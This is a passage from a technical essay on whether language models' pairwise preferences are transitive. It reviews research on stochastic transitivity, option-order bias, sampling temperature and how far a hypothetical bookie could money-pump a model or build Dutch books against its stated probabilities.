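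The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling different prompts could have caused these results, just as pooling people with different rankings can. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In all eight, the deficit was still significantly larger than expected under the null, at the 5% level, for every model and task they report.

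They explain this with a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own rate of coin-toss choices. They summarise each fit by its effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 5 if five have equal weight, and about 1.4 if two split the weight 90% to 10%. The table shows this number for each model and task, followed in brackets by the median excess of the SST deficit over the null when wording and order are fixed.

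| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 4.08 (0.021) | 1.64* (0.024) | 2.99 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 1.99 (0.019) | 2.00 (0.012) | 2.18 (0.017) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 4.48 (0.055) | 1.88 (0.038) | 3.03 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 2.97* (not given) | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.11 (0.0002) |
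| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 1.00 (0.077) | 3.49* (0.058) | 4.86 (0.063) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.041) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 1.00 (0.031) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.011) |

An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge properly. The highest values are also less certain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but did worse with five.

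The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The improvement was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though most models appeared to have more than one ranking on those tasks too.

### Several rankings or uneven noise?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models contain several rankings, but their test rules out only a fixed ranking with the same noise distribution for every item. They describe SST as a property of all random utility models, though, as explained earlier, it holds only for random utility models in the narrow sense. They also list Mazeika's model among those that assume identically distributed noise. But that model gives each item its own spread, so it can violate SST, and an SST deficit doesn't rule it out.

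The table also gives reason to doubt that multiple rankings are the whole explanation. In eight cases, the mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking. A single Bradley–Terry ranking with coin tosses always satisfies SST, yet all eight cases had excess deficits, averaging 0.033. The other 19 cases with a reported deficit averaged only slightly more, at 0.041. If multiple rankings were the main cause, the difference would probably be larger.

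Noise that varies between items or pairs could explain many of the deficits. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems inconsistent about Denver, the 19th largest US city. The fitted mixture ranks Denver third about 41% of the time and 41st the rest of the time. Chawla and colleagues treat these as different rankings, but a model whose population estimates were stable for most cities and very noisy for Denver would behave in much the same way. Denver would then be like item C in the earlier example, whose large spread caused SST to fail. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from correlated noise, and they didn't compare their mixture with a model that has a separate spread for each item.

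The labels could be another source of uneven noise. To stop models from favouring "A" or "B", Chawla and colleagues gave the options random letters. But according to their published algorithm, they drew the letters once for each pair and kept them for every repetition. If a model tends to pick K over Q, this would favour the same item every time in a given order, and repeating the question wouldn't remove the bias. They suggest repeating the test with fixed labels if this is a concern, but didn't do so.

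The triangle inequality would test whether choices come from a mixture of rankings, and weak stochastic transitivity (WST) would test whether they come from one fixed ranking with noise. A fixed ranking satisfies WST however much the noise varies between pairs, provided the higher-ranked item always wins at least half the time. The GPT-OSS example looks like a majority cycle, which would violate WST, so uneven noise around one ranking can't explain it unless the cycle is a sampling accident. Such an accident is possible when a researcher picks one triple out of 19,600.

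Wasson and colleagues tested both conditions using token probabilities, which contain no sampling error. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Presenting the options in both orders gave 60 sets of probabilities.

WST held in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than expected by chance, since random majorities among seven items are transitive only 0.24% of the time. But only 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings, so a pure mixture can't explain the other 47. At least 11 sets failed both tests. These results don't contradict those of Chawla and colleagues, who used different models and questions, but they make it less likely that multiple rankings generally explain language models' inconsistencies.

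### How option order creates cycles

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that Wasson and colleagues compared. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

A preference for the first option can produce a majority cycle even if the underlying ranking is transitive. Suppose a model with logit noise ranks C above B above A, with a gap of s between neighbors, and adds 1.5s to the value of whichever option comes first. If A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C, the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

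| Choice | First option listed first | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 35% |
| B over C | 62% | 35% |
| C over A | 62% | 80% |

With the presentation order fixed, the model's majority choices form a cycle. Neighbouring items are close enough for the order to decide the choice, but the gap between A and C is too large for the order to override. The same pattern appears in Tversky's example of an employer who ignores small differences in test scores. Averaged over the two orders, the model chooses C over B 65% of the time, B over A 65% and C over A 80%, which restores the ranking and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

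Chawla and colleagues controlled for order by analysing each order separately, but this doesn't remove a preference for the first option, because the same item comes first every time a pair appears. Pooling both orders does prevent a constant preference for the first option from causing an SST deficit, but their pooled results also combine different wordings. The best check would fix the wording and average the two orders. They describe a way to average the orders, but the results in their control table are for each order separately.

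When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the options and all six levels of severity, four of the five models satisfied both WST and the mixture conditions. The resulting rankings were similar across models, but for three of the four, they matched none of the rankings from that model's individual sets. Wasson and colleagues therefore regard the apparent consistency as an aggregation artifact. Part of it may be, since averaging over different scenarios can hide real disagreements. But averaging over orders can also reveal a ranking that a preference for the first option had obscured.

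Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as indifference. When the same two outcomes were shown in both orders, larger models picked the same letter both times less often than smaller ones, and did so mainly when they had no clear preference between the outcomes. Treating these answers as a 50–50 choice also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This gives some support to their interpretation, but averaging over the two orders would also improve the predictions if models had real preferences and a constant bias towards one position. Adding a small fee to one option would help to distinguish indifference from bias. An indifferent model should stop choosing an option as soon as it costs more, whereas a biased model would keep paying until the fee outweighed the bias.

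### Changing the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models keep the same preferences across different tasks. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy.

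For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task had a significant effect in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Rewording the question without changing its meaning had a significant effect in 3 of 30 tests (10%). Changing the sampling temperature had a significant effect in 8 of 150 tests (5%), about as many as chance alone would produce at a 5% significance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant effects in 33 of 60 tests (55%).

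They also repeated Mazeika's experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. The ratio was 1.89 for trades between money and human lives. These ratios are unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero, so the largest changes may be partly estimation error.

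This is a serious criticism of treating fitted utilities as a stable property of a model, but it doesn't imply that the model's preferences are cyclic. A model could have a transitive ranking for each task, like Jim's adviser with her three buildings.

Jee and Shaw also found that changing the wording of a question affected a model's film rankings less than changing the task. The rankings from "prefer", "like" and "closer to your taste" had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, about the same as repeated runs with identical wording. When they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to around 0.3. A film critic might well answer those questions differently too, so this change isn't necessarily inconsistent.

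Personas can have an even larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various US politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The model was told to answer as different people, so these differences are a sign of successful role-play rather than noise.

### What a bookie could control

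A bookie who trades with a language model may be able to choose much of the prompt, but not how the model's random draws turn out.

| Source of variation | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nobody controls the individual draws; the operator or provider sets the temperature |
| Option order | Whoever writes the offer, often the bookie |
| Wording | Whoever writes the offer, often the bookie |
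| Task | The operator, though the bookie may be able to add context |
| Persona | The operator, unless the model accepts role-play requests from the bookie |

A bookie can exploit a language model's random sampling only by repeating offers, as with any noisy chooser. Starting a new conversation for each offer favors the bookie, because a refusal doesn't make the next refusal more likely and any random change in the model's ranking happens afresh each time. In a continuing conversation, the model can see its earlier trades, which might make it more consistent or more suspicious.

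The bookie gains more by controlling the order of the options. If the bookie always lists the new item first, the model that treats the first option as worth an extra 1.5s overvalues every swap by 1.5s. This has the same effect on the bookie's income as a cyclic preference of that strength. With the best fees, the bookie earns 0.77s per offer, compared with 0.28s from the noise alone. Yet a researcher who averaged both orders would find that the model satisfied SST. Averaging is a good way to estimate a model's ranking, but it can badly underestimate how much a bookie could earn from the model.

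An operator could defend the model by shuffling the options before presenting them. This would cut the bookie's best income to about 0.42s, which is still more than 0.28s because a bias in a random direction acts as extra noise.

A bookie could gain even more by controlling the model's task. If a model values an item at $100 when writing a school essay and $189 when writing a video script, the same ratio as for money and lives, the bookie could sell it the item for slightly less than $189 during the script and buy it back for slightly more than $100 during the essay. Jim's adviser changes her ranking on a fixed timetable, but this bookie would decide when the model's ranking changed. An operator could prevent this by giving the model the same instructions for every trade and not letting the bookie add to them.

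These calculations assume that a model would pay what its answers imply, but the experiments in this section used hypothetical questions and charged no fees. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated Mazeika's procedure, describes a "utility-behavior gap" in language models. Asking for prices directly may not help. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A bookie would have to make real offers to learn which of these inconsistencies a model would pay for.

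## One language model at different sampling temperatures

An operator can change a language model's sampling temperature without changing the model, the question or the order of the options. This lets researchers study noise by itself, for example by lowering it to see which preferences remain, which is much harder to do with people.

### From token scores to choices

The softmax rule described earlier divides the model's token scores, known as logits, by the temperature T. It then raises e to the power of each result and scales these numbers so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model must answer with a single letter, and the letter for item a scores g more than the letter for item b. Leaving aside any other answers, the model chooses a with probability

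P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

If *g* is 0.3, the model chooses *a* 57% of the time at a temperature of 1, 65% of the time at 0.5 and 88% of the time at 0.15. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

This is the logit formula with T in place of the noise scale s. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, shows that sampling at temperature T gives exactly the same probabilities as adding a separate Gumbel error, multiplied by T, to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total.

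A bookie also needs an exchange rate between scores and dollars. If each extra dollar of value adds k to an item's score, a score gap of g is worth g/k dollars and the noise scale s is T/k. Anyone running an open-weight model can read its scores directly, whereas economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used these scores to test seven open-weight models. For five commercial models, they used repeated answers or reported probabilities. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to reply with one letter. They presented every pair in both orders at a temperature of 1. For most tests, they combined the results from the two orders to cancel any constant preference for the first option.

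The test of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) used triples in which the first two choices implied a ranking of all three portfolios, and checked whether the third choice agreed. A model whose majority choices were random would pass half the time. Eleven models passed at least 95.7% of the time, and four of these never failed. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%, which the paper's summary of the range omits.

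Sampling error could explain some of Haiku's failures, because the researchers estimated its majorities from 25 answers to each question in each order. At that sample size, a model that really chooses one portfolio 55% of the time will show the opposite majority about a fifth of the time. Wording also matters. Gemma 2 9B passed 98.6% of the time with the original question and 89.0% with a reworded one. Sampling error can't explain that drop, because the researchers read Gemma's scores directly.

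The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio. They should have chosen each letter half the time, but most almost always chose the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58% to 42%. Among the open-weight models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It determined 14% of choices when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the researchers matched the two portfolios for overall utility.

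Buchanan and Foster point out that a preference for one letter has no economic consequence if both portfolios are identical. It would have one if either portfolio carried a fee. A bookie who offers similar items for small fees presents the kind of choice that position tends to decide.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also affected the choice between them, although it should have been irrelevant. The average effect corresponds to a change in the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B, the most sensitive model, and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive. The softmax rule keeps these odds constant only if the scores stay the same, and adding an option to the prompt can change the scores. A bookie might be able to use an inferior third option as a decoy, but would first have to find one that shifts the odds in the right direction.

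### Which verdicts depend on temperature

For a one-token answer, changing the temperature T never changes whether the model's choices satisfy WST, because P(a,b) is at least 1/2 whenever the score gap is zero or more, whatever T is. It doesn't change whether they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST) either. A larger gap always gives a larger probability, so if P(a,c) is at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c) at one temperature, it is at all of them. The same argument applies to moderate transitivity.

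The triangle inequality is different because it adds probabilities. Suppose a model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by a gap of 0.3. This is a majority cycle at every temperature, but the triangle sum, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C), changes a great deal with temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing each item over the next | Passes with an observed cycle | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|
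| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | 88% | 69% | 1.64 |
| 0.43 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 57% | 27% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 54% | 25% | 0.61 |

A mixture of rankings can reproduce the probabilities only if the triangle sum is at most 1. This requires each item to win no more than two-thirds of the time, so 0.3/T can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2. A mixture therefore stops fitting when T falls below about 0.43. At a temperature of 1, a researcher who tested only the triangle inequality would find no problem, and the rate of observed cycles would be hard to distinguish from the 25% produced by coin tosses. At a temperature of zero, the same scores produce the same cycle every time.

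This can also happen without a majority cycle. Suppose the score gap is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. These gaps satisfy WST but not moderate transitivity. The triangle sum is 0.84 at a temperature of 1, but it exceeds 1 at temperatures below about 0.57. In general, the triangle inequality holds at every temperature if the scores satisfy moderate transitivity, and otherwise only at high ones. A researcher who can read the scores should therefore check them for moderate transitivity instead of running a triangle test at one arbitrary temperature.

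Large score gaps have the same effect as a low temperature. This might partly explain why the chat and instruct models that Song and colleagues tested failed the mixture test more often than the WST test. More decisive choices can expose violations of the triangle inequality that were previously too small to see.

### What the bookie earns at each temperature

The bookie's best income per offer, from the section on trading three items in a circle, is s · W(exp(m/s − 1)), where m is the average value of a swap. Replacing s with T/k and multiplying the result by k gives the income in score units. For the cycle with gaps of 0.3, km is 0.3, so this is

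T · W(exp(0.3/T − 1)).

The table compares this model with one that has the same noise but no cycle. The last two columns give the results in dollars, assuming that a dollar adds 2 to a score and that each offer costs the bookie 10 cents.

| Temperature | Income × k, with the cycle | Income × k, without the cycle | Profit per offer, with the cycle | Profit per offer, without the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
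| Approaching 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 5.0 cents | −10.0 cents |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −2.5 cents | −7.9 cents |
| 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | −4.0 cents |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 7.5 cents | 3.9 cents |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 21.3 cents | 17.8 cents |

The bookie earns more at a temperature of 1 than at zero, but would earn about 80% as much from a model without a cycle. The model's losses at a temperature of 1 are therefore mostly due to noise. With these costs, the bookie profits from the cycle at temperatures near zero, loses money from about 0.04 to 0.43, and profits again at higher temperatures. Whether the model is exploitable therefore depends on both the temperature and the cost.

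Subtracting the income the bookie would earn without the cycle helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. The cycle adds 0.30 per offer at a temperature near zero, but only 0.07 at a temperature of 1. The preferences are just as cyclic at the higher temperature, but the model accepts only about a quarter of the offers at the best fees, so the bookie collects the value of the cycle less often. A small difference in income at a high temperature can therefore come from a cycle that would cost the model much more at a low one.

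These figures depend on the earlier assumptions about the bookie's formula and also on the assumption that each dollar in fees lowers the score by k. A trading experiment would have to test this by varying the fees, since a model could rank items consistently without responding to fees in this way.

### The same temperature isn't the same noise

Comparing models at the same temperature can be misleading because their scores may be on different scales. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much one extra percentage point of expected return added to each model's score, holding constant the risk measure in their utility formula. The estimates ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B.

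On a $1,000 investment, one percentage point is worth $10. At a temperature of 1, the noise scale is therefore about $6.75 for Gemma and $259 for Llama. If both models responded to fees as they did to expected returns, a bookie could earn up to $1.88 per offer from Gemma's noise and $72 from Llama's, even if neither had a cycle. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.026 to have the same noise scale as Gemma at 1.

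The same problem affects tests that don't involve trading. When the researchers added an irrelevant portfolio, Gemma appeared the least consistent model and Llama the most. But the change in Gemma's odds corresponds to about 1.8 percentage points of return, and the change in Llama's to about 4.2. Llama looked more consistent because its choices were noisier, so a larger change in value had less effect on its probabilities. These conversions are approximate because they use each model's average result.

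The exchange rate k can change with the format of the offers, even for one model. Llama's estimated k fell from 0.039 to 0.020 when the researchers put the portfolios in a compact format, which almost doubled the noise scale in dollars at the same temperature. Researchers who compare exploitability should therefore estimate k for each model with the wording they use for the offers, and either match T/k or show the results across a range of T/k values.

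### Reporting a model's exploitability

A useful report would give the income at several temperatures, including one close to zero, alongside the income from a matched model without a cycle. Researchers who know the three score gaps around the cycle can make this baseline by subtracting the average gap from each. For example, gaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.2, 0 and −0.2, which add up to zero and so fit a single ranking.

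A researcher can't subtract part of a real model's preferences in a live experiment. The bookie can instead use trading one item back and forth as the baseline, because it earns as much as a circle of trades would if the model had no cyclic preference, as explained earlier. The baseline uses the same model and temperature, with the fees that earn the most from those trades. If trading three items in a circle earns clearly more than this baseline, and the score scale is the same for every trade, the difference is evidence of a cyclic preference.

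The report should also give results for both orders of the options, since a preference for whichever option is listed first can earn the bookie as much as a cycle. Reversing the order distinguishes the two explanations, because a cycle remains while the advantage of being listed first moves to the item the model already holds. Trading two items back and forth, with the offered item always listed first, also helps because position bias raises the bookie's income from these trades as well as from the cycle.

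Finally, the report should state what each offer costs and count refused offers, because a pump that gains a lot per completed lap can still lose money per offer on average. The cost should include the tokens that both sides use. A model that reasons at length before each answer may cost far more to exploit than one that replies with a single letter.

### When the model reasons before answering

Most of the results so far apply only when a single token decides the choice. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature affects every token of that reasoning, so changing the temperature can change the majority choice.

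Suppose the model's reasoning can begin in three ways, with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The first always leads it to choose a, and the other two always lead it to choose b. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses a. The probability that it chooses a falls to 58% at a temperature of 0.2 and 38% at 1. Each beginning that leads to b is less likely than the one that leads to a, but the two together are more likely once the temperature exceeds about 0.29. If the choices between the other pairs stayed the same, this switch from a to b as the majority choice could create a majority cycle or remove one.

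Something similar can happen without reasoning when several tokens count as the same answer, such as the letter with and without a space before it. Pooling answers from different wordings can also make the majority depend on temperature. Suppose a's score is 0.6 higher than the other option's with one wording and 0.2 lower with two others. The model then chooses a in 52% of the pooled answers at a temperature of 1, but in 41% at 0.1. This reversal can't happen with only two prompts, such as the two orders of the options, because the pooled majority then always goes to the item with the higher total score.

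Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to position either. Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows the estimated position bias without and with these explanations, in score units, with its size in percentage points of expected return in brackets.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (4.5) | 2.63 (14.4) |
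| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 (3.9) | 1.52 (6.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (2.9) | 2.13 (8.2) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 (1.0) | −1.14 (−1.9) |

A positive number means the model favoured the first option. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so part of the increase in score units reflects the larger scale. But the bias grew even after allowing for this, and Qwen's switched to the second option.

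Position bias becomes more visible at a temperature of zero, because a model that chooses the first of two identical options 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it every time at zero. The wording of the question can also change which token has the highest score. A bookie who controls the prompt can exploit both effects even without sampling noise.

### What the temperature sweeps found

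Several experiments from 2026 found that temperature had little effect on rankings. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two reasonable courses of action, for example one closer to secular values and one closer to religious values. They tested 11 of the models both at temperature zero and at the temperature each developer recommended. No model's average position changed significantly, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, with an agreement score of 0.962, where 1 means identical and unrelated rankings average 0.5.

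This supports using such a test to compare models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a single model keeps the same ranking of options. A model could choose secular values equally often at both temperatures while reversing many individual answers. The main experiment also kept the options in a fixed order, so any position bias was present at both temperatures.

Didenko and colleagues also found that temperature zero isn't perfectly deterministic. When they repeated a scenario at least 30 times, the models' consistency ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median of about 99.5%. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. They cite a Thinking Machines Lab test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the lab made the calculations independent of the batch, every run produced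 the same answer. For a bookie, this noise would be very small unless two options had almost the same score.

Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B at six temperatures from zero to 1, allowing it up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose between two countries. They found about as many significant changes as chance would produce. This suggests that the reversals in the example with three lines of reasoning are not common for this model and these questions, but the evidence is limited. Their test adds up the changes across 105 pairs of countries, so opposite changes cancel out. If a higher temperature brought every pair closer to 50–50, some changes would be positive and others negative, and the test could easily miss them. The test also left out choices that depended on the order of the options, which are probably the ones with the weakest preferences and so the most sensitive to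 temperature.

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that temperature clearly affected repeated rankings. They asked models to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports, at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1. They then compared the five most likely airports in repeated answers, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.81 at 1. Two lists with four airports in common would score 0.67, so even at a temperature of 1 the lists were usually similar but often not identical.

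In that experiment, the temperature affected the numbers the model wrote, not a direct choice between two airports, so the results can't show whether the noise scale of its choices would rise in proportion to temperature. Buchanan and Foster suggest checking this more directly by repeating their estimates at other temperatures. For one-token choices, doubling the temperature should halve the amount by which an extra percentage point of return changes the log odds, while the model's attitude to risk should stay the same.

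### Betting against stated probabilities

A bookie can also exploit a forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other by using a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit against 15 models. They treated each stated probability as a price at which the bookie could buy or sell, and didn't trade with the models.

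Each model was given 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. Each question was asked in a fresh session. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% for the two combined. A bookie could buy a third of a unit of each separate bet and sell a third of a unit of the combined one, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

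Over 100 combinations of share and date, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For each combination, all 14 probabilities could be made consistent by changing each by at most the guaranteed profit, and no smaller limit would be enough. On average, that limit is about 20 percentage points for Mistral and 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B.

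The researchers set the temperature to 1 for every model that allowed it, and the comparison of all 15 models used a single set of answers from each of the other 14. Random variation in the stated numbers could therefore produce the small profit against GPT-OSS-120B even if its average forecasts were consistent. Random variation is much less likely to explain Mistral's result, since the errors would have to be very large. Averaging repeated answers before looking for a Dutch book helps to distinguish random errors from a stable contradiction, because averaging shrinks only independent errors. Andrews and Sarkar included a comparison of this kind, using up to five answers.

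Their results also support testing more than one prompt. Adding irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, and showing the model a recent news headline also raised it significantly. But the profits exclude the cost of asking the questions, and a model might refuse the bets that its probabilities imply. The models were also held to prices they had already given, as the people in Chu and Chu's experiment were.

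In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) used the probability that a model assigned to an affirmative answer, so the results don't depend on which answer the model sampled. The models, which had between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave probabilities that were close to consistent when the format of the question stayed the same. But a bookie could lock in a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by changing the format or by asking about a claim and its negation.

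Part of the explanation may be that models learn to imitate different writers. Dragonevskiy gives the example of two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If 60% of formal text comes from the first author and 60% of informal text comes from the second, a perfect imitator will give the claim a 60% probability in formal text and a 40% probability in informal text. A bookie could sell half a unit at the first price and buy half a unit at the second, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

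Temperature would change this profit, even without any sampling. If the prices came from token probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, they would be 69% and 31%, and the profit would rise to 0.19. As the temperature approached zero, the prices would approach 100% and 0%, and the profit would approach 0.50. But if the original prices were 90% and 70%, the profit would start at the same 0.10, fall to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.5 and disappear as the temperature approached zero. Lowering the temperature therefore widens a disagreement about which answer is more likely, but hides a disagreement about how likely it is.

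Training can hide inconsistency in a similar way. Dragonevskiy trained models against an opponent that searched for profitable bets, which cut the profit from negated claims by a factor of about 100. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, inconsistency fell to near zero largely because the model had become almost certain of most of its answers. A bookie could no longer profit from contradictions between those answers, but could still win by betting against the wrong ones.
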